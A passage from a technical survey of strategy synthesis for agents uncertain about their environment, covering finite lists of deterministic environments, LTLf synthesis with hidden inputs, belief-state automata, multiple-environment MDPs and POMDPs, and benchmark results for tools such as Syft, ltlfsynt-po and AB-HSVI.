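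No memoryless strategy works. Such a strategy is a table with one action for each observation, and the agent's first observation is "at A" in all three environments. A move north, south or west would hit the edge of at least one of them, and waiting would leave the car at A forever, so the entry for "at A" must be "east". In Grid 1 this takes the car to the second cell of the top row, where the agent observes nothing. The table now needs an entry for "nothing":

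- "East" puts the car on the track at the same moment as the train.
- "West" takes it back to A, and it shuttles between the two cells forever.
- "South" takes it to the cell below, where it again observes nothing and can go no further south.
- "North" is impossible, and "wait" keeps the car where it is for good.

The agent can succeed if it has memory. The table below follows the run that De Giacomo and colleagues give, with each cell written as (row, column).

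| Moment | Grid 1: car, train | Grid 2: car, train | Cave: hero | Observations in Grid 1, Grid 2, cave | Next actions in Grid 1, Grid 2, cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1), (1,3) | (2,1), (2,2) | (1,1) | at A, at A, at A | east, east, east |
| 1 | (1,2), (2,3) | (2,2), (1,2) | (1,2) | nothing, danger, nothing | wait, east, wait |
| 2 | (1,2), (1,3) | (2,3), (1,3) | (1,2) | nothing, nothing, nothing | east, east, east |
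| 3 | (1,3), (2,3) | (2,4), (1,4) | (1,3) | danger, nothing, danger | east, west, east |
| 4 | (1,4), (1,3) | (2,3), (1,3) | (1,4) | nothing, nothing, nothing | south, west, south |
| 5 | (2,4), (2,3) | (2,2), (1,2) | (2,4) | nothing, danger, danger | |

At moment 0 the relation links all three environments, so the agent must take the same action in each. After the move east, the agent observes danger in Grid 2 and nothing in the other two. The relation no longer links Grid 2 to the others, so from then on the search can choose actions there independently. The car in Grid 2 keeps going east because the operating rules forbid it to wait. The car in Grid 1 has to wait because another move east would take it under the train. The hero in the cave must also wait, even though nothing there requires it, because the agent cannot yet distinguish the cave from Grid 1.

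At moment 2 the agent observes nothing in all three environments, but Grid 2 stays separate because its history contains the earlier "danger". Grid 1 and the cave remain linked until moment 5. By then the car in Grid 1 has reached B, which the agent cannot detect, while the hero in the cave stands beside the pit and the agent observes danger. All three environments are now separate, so no further split is possible.

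Each branch can now settle into a loop. In Grid 1 the car returns the way it came and waits one step at A, which brings the train back to its starting position after ten moves in all. In Grid 2 one more move west takes the car to A. If the train also goes back the way it came, both are in their starting positions after six moves. The hero goes south to the gold and then retraces his steps. On later rounds he can skip the wait, so each of those rounds takes ten moves. The product advances all three environments together, so its loop takes 30 moves, or three rounds in Grid 1, five in Grid 2 and three in the cave.

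### From the run to condition-action rules

The run still consists of vectors with an entry for every environment, but the agent is in only one and doesn't know which. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore convert the run into a graph of rules of the form "[observation] action". Their procedure goes through the run from the start. At each step it groups the environments that the relation links, writes one rule for each group, and processes the rest of the run separately for each group. When it reaches the end of the loop, it draws an arrow back to the node where the loop began.

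In the example, the graph starts with the rule "[at A] east". The next node has two rules, "[danger] east" and "[nothing] wait". An agent that observes danger there takes the branch for Grid 2 and continues with "[nothing] east", "[nothing] west" and "[nothing] west". It turns around at B even though it cannot detect B, because the sequence of nodes determines when it changes direction.

The graph has no rule for a history that none of the listed environments can produce. If the agent made its first move east and again observed "at A", no rule would apply, and the designer would know that the list was incomplete. This check is only partial, because an unlisted environment may produce observations that the rules cover.

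De Giacomo and colleagues build the strategy into the agent by adding the current node of the graph to its internal state. The agent can then choose each action using only its internal state and latest observation. They prove that the resulting agent never breaks the original operating rules and always has a permitted action.

### A separate goal for each environment

The same search works when each environment has its own goal. The goal automaton for environment i then reads that environment's states instead of its signals, and the run must satisfy k different automata instead of k copies of one. The relation still depends only on what the agent observes.

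In the example, De Giacomo and colleagues also require that the car in Grid 1 never enter cell (2,2). A formula about signals could not express this, because that cell emits "nothing", as three other cells do. In the cave, they require only that the hero avoid the pit and the Wumpus and reach the gold after each visit to the starting cell. The routine for Grid 1 described above never enters (2,2), so the same strategy meets the new goals. A restriction in one environment can still affect another. If the car in Grid 1 had to avoid some cell before moment 5, any detour it made would also change the hero's route through the cave.

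### Reaching a state and stopping

Hu and De Giacomo had already solved the problem, without Büchi automata or loops, for goals that only require the agent to reach some state and stop. Their method adds a "stop" action, which the agent may use only where the goal holds, and a record of the environments in which it has stopped. Once the agent stops in an environment, that environment's state no longer changes, and the search succeeds when the agent has stopped in all of them. This turns the task into a classical planning problem, with one known starting state and no observations, so existing planners can solve it.

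The equal-action rule also applies to stopping. If the agent cannot distinguish two environments, it must stop in both at the same moment, and the goal must hold in both at that moment. The robot that cannot detect B must therefore make five moves when the row may have five or six cells, although four would be enough in the shorter row.

Hu and De Giacomo also show that solving a finite list of environments is sometimes enough to solve an infinite set. They consider problems in which a state consists of m yes-or-no facts and a number n that counts what remains to be done, such as trees to fell. An action lowers n by one or leaves it unchanged, and its effect is the same for every n above zero. The agent can observe whether n is zero but not how large it is, and the goal requires n to be zero. The environments differ only in the starting value of n. They prove that one plan works for every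 starting value exactly when one plan works for all the values from 0 to 2ᵐ.

To see why, suppose a plan that works for these values starts from n = 2ᵐ. On the way down to zero, n passes through 2ᵐ + 1 values, but the facts have only 2ᵐ combinations, so some combination must occur at two different values of n. Redirecting the plan from the later occurrence to the earlier one creates a loop that lowers n by a fixed amount each time. From a larger starting value, the agent repeats the loop until n is small enough for the rest of the original plan to finish.

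The row of cells fits this pattern if the robot can move only to the right. There are no yes-or-no facts, so m = 0 and the list needs only two rows, one in which the robot starts at B and one in which B is the next cell. The plan "if you observe B, stop; otherwise move right and stop" works in both. If we redirect this plan after the move so that the robot returns to the beginning of the plan, we get "move right until you observe B".

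## Computing a strategy when hidden inputs change during the task

The search over a finite list requires each environment to have only one possible future for a given choice of actions. A building that a robot shares with people doesn't meet this requirement, because the environment sets new inputs at every step, such as which doors are open and where people are standing. The robot sees only some of these inputs, and its strategy must succeed for every possible sequence of the hidden ones. A single hidden yes-or-no input has 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps, and each further step doubles that number.

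An algorithm can avoid listing the possible sequences of hidden inputs by keeping a belief state, the set of situations compatible with the observations so far. If two sequences lead to the same situation, the agent's remaining task is the same, so the algorithm doesn't need to record which one occurred.

A game from Tabajara and Vardi's *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) shows how this works. A target sits on a line of positions and must move one place left or right at every step. The agent never sees it, but guesses a position at each step and learns whether the guess was right. With four positions, the belief state starts as {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the agent can win with the guesses 2, 3, 3, 2:

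- After a miss at 2, the target was at 1, 3 or 4, so it moves to 2, 3 or 4.
- After a miss at 3, it was at 2 or 4, so it moves to 1 or 3.
- After another miss at 3, it was at 1, so it moves to 2, where the last guess hits it.

A belief state can also grow. If the agent knows that the target is at 2 but guesses 1, the target may next be at 1 or 3. With a finite list of deterministic environments, by contrast, an environment that the agent's observations have ruled out stays ruled out.

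### The same stopping time for every hidden sequence

In De Giacomo and Vardi's formulation, a strategy wins if every run it can produce satisfies the goal formula φ, whatever values the hidden variables take.

The agent must also choose when to stop using only what it observes, so Alon and colleagues put the quantifiers in this order:

For every visible sequence there is a step k such that, for every hidden sequence, the run up to step k satisfies φ.

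Suppose the goal is to stop after one step if a hidden input u was true at the start, and after two steps if it was false. Each hidden sequence has a correct stopping time, but the agent has no winning strategy because it can't tell which time is correct.

Read literally, Tabajara and Vardi's definition lets k depend on the hidden inputs as well. Their algorithms are stricter, because the agent can stop only when every situation in its belief state satisfies the goal.

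### Building the belief-state automaton

A situation in the target game is just a position, but for a general LTLf goal it must also include how much of the goal the run has already met. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, whose current state records everything about the run so far that still matters to the goal. A belief state is a set of these automaton states. After each step, the new belief state contains every state the automaton could reach from any state in the old one, under any hidden values that fit the agent's observation.

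Alon and colleagues build the belief states directly from the formula. They use a technique called formula progression, which rewrites the goal after each step into a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. It also produces a flag, which is "yes" if the run would satisfy the goal by stopping there. Two rules show the idea:

- If p holds now, F p becomes "true" with the flag "yes". Otherwise F p remains, with the flag "no".
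- If p holds now, G p remains, with the flag "yes". Otherwise it becomes "false" with the flag "no".

To progress "A and B", the algorithm progresses A and B separately, then uses "and" to join the two remainders and to join the two flags. It handles the other logical connectives the same way.

When some inputs are hidden, the agent doesn't know which remainder applies. Alon and colleagues handle this with what they call observable progression. For a formula ψ and visible values w, the algorithm progresses ψ once for every combination h of hidden values and joins all the results with "and":

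fpObs(ψ, w) = ⋀ fp(ψ, w and h), over all hidden values h.

The remainders must be joined with "and" because the rest of the run has to work whichever hidden values occurred. The flags must be joined the same way because the agent may stop only if the goal holds in every case. For example, if p is hidden and the goal is G p, one remainder is G p and the other is "false". Their conjunction is "false", which is correct because the agent can't guarantee the goal.

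Repeating this step for every visible input and every output gives the belief-state automaton. Alon and colleagues prove that it accepts a visible sequence exactly when every full run that fits the sequence satisfies the goal. The process ends because every remainder is a logical combination of parts of the original formula, and merging equivalent combinations leaves only finitely many. Merging also keeps the construction within doubly exponential bounds, which is already the worst case for synthesis when the agent sees everything.

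### Working back from success

The belief-state automaton reads only visible inputs and the agent's own outputs, so the problem becomes a reachability game with no hidden inputs. The agent tries to reach a point where it may stop, and the environment may choose visible inputs that work against it.

The algorithm solves this game backwards. It starts with the set W₀ of accepting states, where the agent may stop. It then adds every state from which the agent can be sure of entering the set in one step:

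Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ ∪ {s : for every visible input there is an output that leads from s into Wⱼ}.

This version suits a controller that reads the current input before it sets its output. De Giacomo and Vardi's agent sets its output first, so it needs one output that works for every input. In either case the algorithm stops when a round adds no new states, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states.

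The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the starting state is in the final set. In a state that joined in round j + 1, it chooses an output that leads into Wⱼ, so it gets at least one round closer to success at every step. If the starting state is outside the final set, visible inputs can keep the run outside the set forever, and wherever the agent stops, some hidden sequence makes the run violate the goal.

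### An example with one hidden input

Alon and colleagues illustrate the construction with the controller described earlier, which reads i and sets o while a further input u may be hidden. In LTLf its goal is Ψ = ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂, where

ψ₁ = G F u → F(i ↔ o)

ψ₂ = G F ¬u → F(i ∨ o).

ψ₁ applies when u is true at the last step, and ψ₂ when it is false. The formula i ↔ o means that i and o are equal. The table gives the result of progressing Ψ through one step.

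| i | o | What remains | May stop if u is true | May stop if u is false | May stop if u is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| true | false | ψ₁ | no | yes | no |
| false | true | ψ₁ | no | yes | no |
| false | false | ψ₂ | yes | no | no |

A controller that sees u can always stop after one step. It sets o to true if i is true, and to the opposite of u if i is false.

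A controller that can't see u must use the last column, which has a "yes" only when i and o are both true. If i starts out true, the controller sets o to true and stops. If i starts out false, neither value of o lets it stop, because each works for only one value of u.

The controller needs only one more step from either remainder. It sets o to true if ψ₂ remains and copies i if ψ₁ remains. The backward computation adds ψ₁ and ψ₂ in the first round and Ψ in the second, so the controller needs at most two steps.

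Seeing i matters even more to the controller than seeing u. If the controller had to set o before reading i, it would have no winning strategy even if it could see u, because the environment could keep u true and make i differ from o at every step.

### The first tools

Synthesis with hidden inputs was a purely theoretical subject until Tabajara and Vardi implemented it, as far as they knew for the first time. They extended Syft, a tool for LTLf synthesis when the agent sees everything, with three methods:

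- The belief-state method builds a deterministic automaton for the goal and then tracks sets of its states.
- The projection method, which De Giacomo and Vardi proposed, builds an automaton for runs that violate the goal and erases the hidden variables from it. The result accepts a visible sequence if some hidden sequence could turn it into a violation. Swapping acceptance and rejection then gives the sequences that are safe to stop on.
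- The logical method writes "for every hidden sequence" into a formula of a richer logic, monadic second-order logic (MSO), and passes it to MONA, a program that translates such formulas into automata of the smallest possible size.

Tabajara and Vardi tested them on the target game and two others. In the coin game, the agent flips one coin in a ring at each turn and sees how it lands, after which the environment may secretly swap the two coins next to it. The agent wins when all the coins show heads. With three coins, it has no winning strategy. With an even number of coins, four or more, it can win by turning all the even-numbered coins to heads and then all the odd-numbered ones. While the agent works on the even coins, the environment can swap only odd ones. When the agent moves on to the odd coins, the environment can swap only even ones, which all show heads by then.

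In the other game, Private Peek, two players slide perforated plates in and out of a box, and the first to get a clear view through the box wins. The agent sees only half of its opponent's plates, rounded down.

Each run had up to eight hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The projection method has the best worst-case bound but usually performed worst. It has an advantage only when the nondeterministic automaton for a formula is much smaller than the deterministic one. The two were the same size in the target game, and the nondeterministic one was slightly larger in the other two games.

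The logical method solved the games fastest once it had an automaton, but often failed to build one. It ran out of time or memory beyond eight positions in the target game and beyond six coins in the coin game. The other two methods built their initial automata for up to ten coins but couldn't solve the game with more than five. Tabajara and Vardi concluded that users need several algorithms and that the best choice depends on the problem.

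### Building and solving together

All three methods finish building the automaton before they start solving the game. Alon and colleagues' tool, ltlfsynt-po, builds the automaton while solving the game. It expands a belief state only when the game requires it, and stops as soon as it finds the answer. In the example above, if it expands ψ₂ first, it can find the winning strategy without expanding ψ₁.

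The tool also avoids progressing the formula separately for each combination of inputs and outputs, since twenty variables have more than a million combinations. It stores all the results for a belief state in one decision diagram, which tests one variable at a time and ends each branch with a remainder and a flag. To hide u, the tool replaces every test of u with the conjunction of that test's two branches. Hidden variables are tested last, so these replacements affect only the lowest parts of the diagram.

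Alon and colleagues compared ltlfsynt-po with Syft's belief-state and logical methods, leaving out projection because of its earlier results. They used 1,617 instances of Tabajara and Vardi's games and 150 instances of two-player games from an annual synthesis competition. The competition games had no hidden inputs, so the researchers hid a random half of each game's inputs and repeated this ten times with different choices. Each run had a 90-second limit.

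They also tested a version of their own tool that builds the whole belief-state automaton before solving the game. The table gives the speedup of ltlfsynt-po over the better of the two Syft methods and over this version.

| Family | Instances | Speedup over Syft | Speedup over building first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 8 | 126.6 | 16.5 |
| Moving target | 9 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Private Peek | 1,600 | 126.0 | 1.2 |
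| Chomp | 22 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Single counter | 20 | 7,892.8 | 4.5 |
| Double counter | 20 | 915.8 | 5.1 |
| Nim | 88 | 32.1 | 4.6 |

Alon and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the new way of building the automaton. Dividing the first speedup by the second gives a rough check, assuming both cover the same instances. The new construction accounts for a factor of about 108 in Private Peek and about 1,800 in the single-counter problems. In the coin game, the factor is only about 8, less than the gain from building and solving together. In Chomp, nearly all the gain comes from building and solving together.

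The tools gave the same answer about whether a winning strategy existed in every case they solved, and ltlfsynt-po solved many problems that Syft couldn't finish. But the tools still can't solve large problems. For the competition games, Alon and colleagues plot fewer than 70 solved instances out of 150, so more than half seem to have been too hard for any tool to solve within the time limit. Randomly hidden inputs may also behave differently from inputs a real sensor would miss.

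Reaching an accepting state once isn't enough for goals about infinite runs. *Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs* (Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues) describes a method for LTL that resembles projection. The method builds a Büchi automaton for the visible sequences that some hidden sequence could turn into a violation. It then converts this automaton into a deterministic one for the opposite condition and solves the resulting game. Their software library, Spot, includes both this method and ltlfsynt-po.

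### When a belief state is not enough

In the games so far, the agent can choose its output from its current belief state alone. This can fail when chance affects the result and the agent must reach its target with probability one. The following example simplifies a counterexample from Chatterjee and Doyen's *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*.

An agent has two buttons, A and B. Before it starts, an opponent secretly chooses which one works. Pressing the working button opens a door with probability ½, and pressing the other does nothing. The agent observes only whether the door has opened.

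After any number of failures, either button could still be the working one, because the agent may have been unlucky. The belief state therefore never changes while the door stays shut. A deterministic strategy that depends only on the belief state presses the same button every time, so it never opens the door if the opponent has chosen the other one. Alternating between A and B opens the door with probability one, but the agent has to remember which button it pressed last, even though this gives it no information about which button works.

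The problem doesn't arise in the LTLf games because a winning agent there gets closer to success at every step and never needs to return to the same belief state. In the button game, no number of presses is sure to be enough, so the agent may have to act in the same belief state repeatedly.

Chatterjee and Doyen solve this by adding a second set, the obligation set, to the agent's memory. It contains the possible situations in which the agent has not yet had a chance of reaching the target. It starts with both "A works" and "B works". Pressing A removes "A works", and pressing B then empties the set, after which the agent refills it from the belief state and starts again. A strategy that empties the set infinitely often, unless it reaches the target first, succeeds with probability one. They prove that the original game has a deterministic winning strategy exactly when this enlarged game,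 where the agent sees everything relevant, has one.

Choosing a button at random each time would also open the door with probability one, without any memory of earlier presses. In general, belief states are enough for randomized strategies if the agent can see which action its random choice produced and the opponent sees everything. If the agent can't see its own random choices, belief states may again not be enough. Earlier papers had assumed or claimed otherwise, and Chatterjee and Doyen report that the researchers behind one of them acknowledged the error.

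## Computing a strategy when the environments are probabilistic

In the button game, pressing the right button opened the door only some of the time, so no number of presses was certain to be enough. When the environments behave randomly, a designer often has to accept a guarantee that holds only with some probability. For example, a doctor may want one course of treatment that works with high probability in each of two populations, even if the doctor cannot test which population a patient belongs to. Raskin and Sankur (2014) gave this example when they introduced a model for such problems in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*.

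In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is. A multiple-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs with the same states and actions but different probabilities. The agent stays in one of these MDPs for the whole task. It sees the state at every step, so it is uncertain only about which MDP it is in. Its strategy may choose actions at random.

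### Four guarantees

A designer can ask for any of four guarantees. In each case, the same strategy has to work in every environment.

- **Sure winning:** every run that the strategy can produce meets the goal.
- **Almost-sure winning:** the strategy meets the goal with probability 1. Some runs may fail, but their total probability is zero.
- **Limit-sure winning:** for every ε > 0, some strategy meets the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer may need a different strategy for each ε.
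- **Winning with probability λ:** the strategy meets the goal with probability at least λ.

For goals that only require the agent to avoid certain states, sure and almost-sure winning are the same, because a run that breaks such a goal does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a positive probability. In a single MDP, almost-sure and limit-sure winning are also the same for all the goals in this section, but they can differ when there are several environments.

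### A missing card and a duplicate card

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, show the difference with two card games. In one, a standard deck of 52 is missing one card. The agent may ask to see the top card as often as it likes, and the dealer puts the card back and shuffles each time. The agent can end the game at any point by naming a card, and it wins if that card is the missing one. If it never names a card, it loses. There are 52 environments, one for each possible missing card.

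The agent can keep drawing until it has seen 51 different cards and then name the remaining one. This takes about 230 draws on average. Any particular card in the deck stays unseen through 500 draws with probability (50/51)⁵⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one of the 51 is still unseen is at most

51 × (50/51)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0026,

or 0.26 per cent. After 1,000 draws the bound is about one in eight million. The probability of drawing forever is therefore zero, and the strategy wins almost surely. It does not win surely, because the same card could come up every time.

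In the other game, someone has added a second copy of one card, and the agent must name the duplicate. Each draw shows the duplicated card with probability 2/53 and any other card with probability 1/53. If the agent has seen card c n times and card d m times, its draws are 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ times as likely if c is the duplicate as they are if d is. This ratio can become very large but is always finite, so no sequence of draws rules out any card. Any draws that lead the agent to name c could also have occurred with d as the duplicate, in which case the agent would be wrong, so no strategy wins with probability 1.

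But the agent can get as close to 1 as it wants by drawing many times and naming the card it has seen most often. A standard bound on the chance that some other card has come up at least as often as the duplicate after n draws is

52 × ((50 + 2√2)/53)ⁿ.

For 3,000 draws this is about 0.3 per cent. The agent therefore needs about six times as many draws as in the missing-card game to get a similar bound. Bad luck also has worse consequences in the duplicate-card game, because misleading draws make the agent name the wrong card, while an agent that has not yet seen all 51 cards in the missing-card game just keeps drawing.

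### Winning with probability 1

A transition is revealing if it is possible in some of the environments but not in all of them. Drawing the seven of clubs is revealing in the missing-card game, because it rules out the environment where that card is missing. No draw is revealing in the duplicate-card game. The agent's knowledge is the set of environments in which everything it has seen so far was possible. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges point out in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) that this set can only shrink.

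Exact probabilities do not matter for almost-sure winning. If the agent can keep retrying something that has the same positive chance of success each time, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, whether that chance is a half or a thousandth. In *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024), Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges therefore keep track of which environments are still possible and ignore how likely each one is.

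Chatterjee and colleagues give a recursive algorithm that works in the same way. It handles parity goals, which assign a number to every state and require the smallest number that recurs forever to be even. A suitable automaton turns any LTL goal into a goal of this kind. To solve the problem for a set of environments, the algorithm first solves it for the smaller sets that revealing transitions can lead to. It then takes three steps:

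1. For each revealing transition, it checks whether the agent can win with probability 1 from the new state, given the environments that are still possible. It replaces the new state with "won" if so and "lost" if not.
2. For each environment separately, it finds the states from which an agent that knew the environment could win with probability 1. It keeps the states that qualify in every environment.
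3. It removes every state from which the agent cannot be sure of staying among the kept states, whichever environment it is in. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the missing-card game with three cards, an agent that knows card 3 is missing wins by naming it. If the agent knows only that the missing card is 2 or 3, drawing card 1 tells it nothing new, but drawing either of the other two reveals which card is missing. It can therefore win with probability 1 by drawing until this happens. At the start, any draw leaves two candidates, and the algorithm has already computed that the agent can win from there with probability 1.

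In the two-door example, the starting state passes step 2 because an agent that knew the environment would open the correct door. It fails step 3 because each door leads to "lost" in one of the environments. The algorithm therefore removes the starting state and correctly finds that the agent cannot win with probability 1.

Step 2 uses a separate strategy for each environment, but we need a single strategy that works in all of them. The agent can follow the strategy for environment 1 for a fixed number of steps, then the strategy for environment 2, and so on, starting again with the first strategy after the last. It stops switching if it reaches "won" or a group of states where the current strategy, in its own environment, would stay forever and meet the goal. In the button game, this means alternating between the buttons.

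Whenever the agent follows the strategy for its actual environment, it has at least some fixed chance of entering such a group. With probability 1, it therefore eventually stops switching, though possibly while following the strategy for a different environment. The agent still succeeds in that case. Every transition that this strategy uses within the group is also possible in the actual environment, because step 1 would otherwise have replaced it. If the actual environment also allows transitions out of the group, they are revealing, and step 3 ensures that they lead to "won". The agent therefore either stays in the group and meets the goal or leaves it and wins, though it may never learn which environment it is in.

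### Learning by sampling

For limit-sure winning, the agent can also learn from transitions that are possible in every environment but more likely in some than in others. Suppose that an action leads to a certain state with probability p in one group of environments, and that this probability differs from p by at least η in all the others. If the agent can return and repeat the action as often as it likes, it can take it N times and count how often that state follows. If the observed frequency is within η/2 of p, the agent continues with a strategy for the first group, and otherwise with a strategy for the others. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent trials, its chance of choosing the wrong group is at most

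2e^(−Nη²/2).

An agent can distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.6 with at most a 1 per cent chance of error after 1,060 trials. A difference of 0.01 would require a hundred times as many.

An agent can also rule out an environment when a strategy that would probably have worked there fails. In an example with the same structure as one from Chatterjee and colleagues, a door is either jammed, in which case each push opens it with probability ½, or locked, in which case pushing never helps. The agent may also ring a bell once. If the door is locked, someone opens it, but if it is jammed, ringing loses the game. Pushing up to 20 times and then ringing if the door is still closed always works if the door is locked, and fails only about once in a million if it is jammed. No strategy wins with probability 1 in both environments, because an agent that never rings loses when the door is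 locked, and an agent that rings after any finite number of pushes may lose when it is jammed.

The algorithm for limit-sure winning uses both methods. It handles revealing transitions as before, then looks for regions where the agent can stay indefinitely in every environment and where some transition's probability differs between environments. It marks such a region as won if the agent could win limit-surely within each of the two groups of environments that sampling the transition separates.

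After that, the algorithm looks for states where the agent can safely test one environment, as pushing tests whether the door is jammed. From such a state, the agent has a strategy that wins with probability 1 in that environment and only leads to states from which the agent can still win limit-surely in the others. The agent wins limit-surely from every state where it can reach, with probability 1, either a safe test or a state already marked as won. With many environments, the difficulty is finding an order in which the agent can safely rule them out.

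### When the agent has to randomize

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deterministic strategies, called pure in this literature, are enough for both almost-sure and limit-sure winning. A randomized strategy amounts to drawing a deterministic strategy at random before the start and then following it. If the randomized strategy fails with probability at most ε in each of k environments, its failure probabilities add up to at most kε. This sum is the average of the same sum for the deterministic strategies it draws from, so at least one of them has a sum of at most kε and therefore fails with probability at most kε in every environment. This bound is zero when ε is zero, which covers almost-sure winning, and can be made arbitrarily small when ε can, which covers limit-sure winning.

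The calculation gives no guarantee in the two-door example, where the best strategy is to flip a fair coin and kε is 1. Raskin and Sankur use an example with the same structure to show that a randomized strategy can have a higher worst-case value than every deterministic one.

The best mix can even consist of actions that an agent who knew the environment would never choose. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two environments, where action a is best in one and action b is best in the other. Choosing between a and b with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Choosing randomly between two other actions, c and d, guarantees 0.75, although neither is best in either environment.

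The agent may also need unlimited memory. In another example from Raskin and Sankur, the agent collects evidence until the game, at a random moment, makes it bet on an environment. The best strategy is to bet on the one the evidence favours, which requires an exact tally that can grow without limit. An agent with a fixed amount of memory cannot always keep this tally, but with enough memory it can get as close to the best result as the designer wants.

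### Unknown environments and random environments

If a designer knows how often each environment occurs, she can turn the multiple-environment MDP into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. She adds the environment's identity to the state as a fixed component that the agent cannot see. The frequencies become the probabilities of the starting states.

This doesn't work if an adversary chooses the environment. Every POMDP has a deterministic strategy that does at least as well as any randomized one, because the average result of a mix cannot exceed that of its best member. The two-door problem requires a coin flip, so no POMDP can represent it under the worst-case standard. Conversely, an agent in a POMDP can lose track of the state at any time, whereas an agent in a multiple-environment MDP that has identified its environment stays sure of it.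 Chatterjee and colleagues therefore call the two models incomparable, and show that several questions undecidable for POMDPs have algorithms for multiple-environment MDPs.

The card game from Bordais and Raskin, in which one card type is twice as common as the other, shows that the best strategy can depend on whether strategies are judged by their worst case or their average. If the player must now guess the common type after a single draw, guessing the type he has drawn wins with probability ⅔ in both environments, and no strategy guarantees more. But if he knows that type 2 is the common one three times in four, the strategy with the best average is to guess type 2 whatever he draws. By Bayes' rule, the probability that type 2 is the common one is 6/7 after he draws type 2 and 3/5 after he draws type 1. Always guessing type 2 wins three-quarters of all games, but it loses every game in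 which type 1 is the common one.

Bordais and Raskin also use such updates to approximate worst-case values below 1. Their algorithm starts from a given prior and tracks the agent's belief, a probability distribution over the environments. The belief changes only at transitions whose probabilities differ between environments. After enough of these transitions, at least one environment has very likely become almost impossible. The algorithm then drops that environment, which changes the value by at most the environment's remaining probability. When only one environment remains, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The worst-case value equals the lowest value over all priors, and similar priors have similar values, so the designer can run the algorithm on a fine grid of priors and take the lowest result.

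All these methods rely on the environment staying the same throughout the task. Many older models with uncertain probabilities let an adversary choose the probabilities again at every step. Raskin and Sankur point out that such models give overly pessimistic results because they don't account for what the agent has learned. If the dealer in the missing-card game could swap the missing card for another between draws, the agent could not work out from earlier draws which card was currently missing.

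### When the agent sees only part of the state

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, add hidden states to the model. Their example is a programme to protect an endangered bird species, where experts disagree about how the population will develop and what observations of it mean. Each expert's description is a POMDP, and a multi-environment POMDP is a finite set of them with the same states, actions and observations. The aim is to find the policy whose expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, is highest in the worst of these POMDPs. The experts must measure rewards on the same scale, because otherwise the worst environment could be the one whose expert used smaller numbers.

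Bovy and colleagues reduce this to a single POMDP with a set of possible initial beliefs, which they call an adversarial-belief POMDP. As in the conversion above, they make the environment a hidden, unchanging part of the state. But they let an adversary choose any distribution over the environments instead of fixing the probabilities of the starting states.

They also prove that uncertainty about how the state changes can be converted into uncertainty about what the agent sees. The converted model runs a copy of every environment in parallel, and the unknown environment determines only which copy produces the agent's observations and rewards. This model resembles the product automaton for a finite list of deterministic environments, and its size also grows exponentially with the number of environments.

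To compute a policy, they describe each deterministic policy by a vector α, whose entry αᵢ is its expected reward in environment i. A mix that uses each policy with probability y(α) earns the weighted average of these vectors. Finding the best mix is then a linear program:

maximize v, subject to Σ y(α)αᵢ ≥ v for every environment i,

where the sum runs over all the policies, and the probabilities y(α) are non-negative and add up to 1. At the two doors, "always left" has the vector (1, 0) and "always right" has (0, 1), and the solution is again the fair coin. A matching linear program finds the adversary's best distribution over the environments.

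An agent can carry out the mix by drawing one policy at the start and following it throughout, which takes memory. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that an agent may be unable to do this if it acts only on the time and its latest observation, because it then has to make its random choices independently at each step.

For a task with a fixed number of steps, the exact method of Bovy, Suilen and colleagues builds the vectors backwards from the last step. A policy for t steps consists of an action and, for each observation that might follow, a policy for the remaining t − 1 steps. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 policies for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. The method can discard any policy if another does at least as well from every state, but the number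 of policies still grows very quickly.

Their approximate method, AB-HSVI, handles tasks without a fixed end. It adapts heuristic search value iteration, an existing POMDP algorithm that searches forward from one initial belief and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. Before each search, AB-HSVI solves a linear program to find the initial belief where the lower bound is smallest, and searches from there. It stops when the two bounds at that belief differ by less than a chosen amount. A suitable mix of the policies that give the lower bound then guarantees at least this smallest value for every initial belief. No strategy can guarantee more than the upper bound at the belief where the search stopped, so the mix is within the chosen amount of the best possible guarantee.

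### How large a problem the tools can solve

Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on two families of problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. The bird problems had three to five states, actions and experts, and were deliberately hard. The tool finished five of seven problems when the experts disagreed only about the observations, two when they disagreed only about how the state changes, and one when they disagreed about both. In a sample of 100 random problems with three states, three actions and three experts who disagreed about how the state changes, it finished 65 in less than 30 seconds each.

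In the other family, RockSample, a robot on a grid collects rocks without knowing which are valuable. The table gives times in seconds for problems with one valuable rock, so there are as many environments as rocks. A dash means that Bovy and colleagues report no result.

| Grid | States | Two rocks, near | Two rocks, far | Three rocks, near | Three rocks, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 115 | 115 |
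| 3 × 3 | 19 | 53 | 170 | 269 | 1,072 |
| 4 × 4 | 33 | 131 | 1,589 | 788 | over an hour |
| 5 × 5 | 51 | 331 | over an hour | 1,794 | over an hour |
| 6 × 6 | 73 | 640 | – | 2,556 | – |
| 7 × 7 | 99 | 1,281 | – | over an hour | – |

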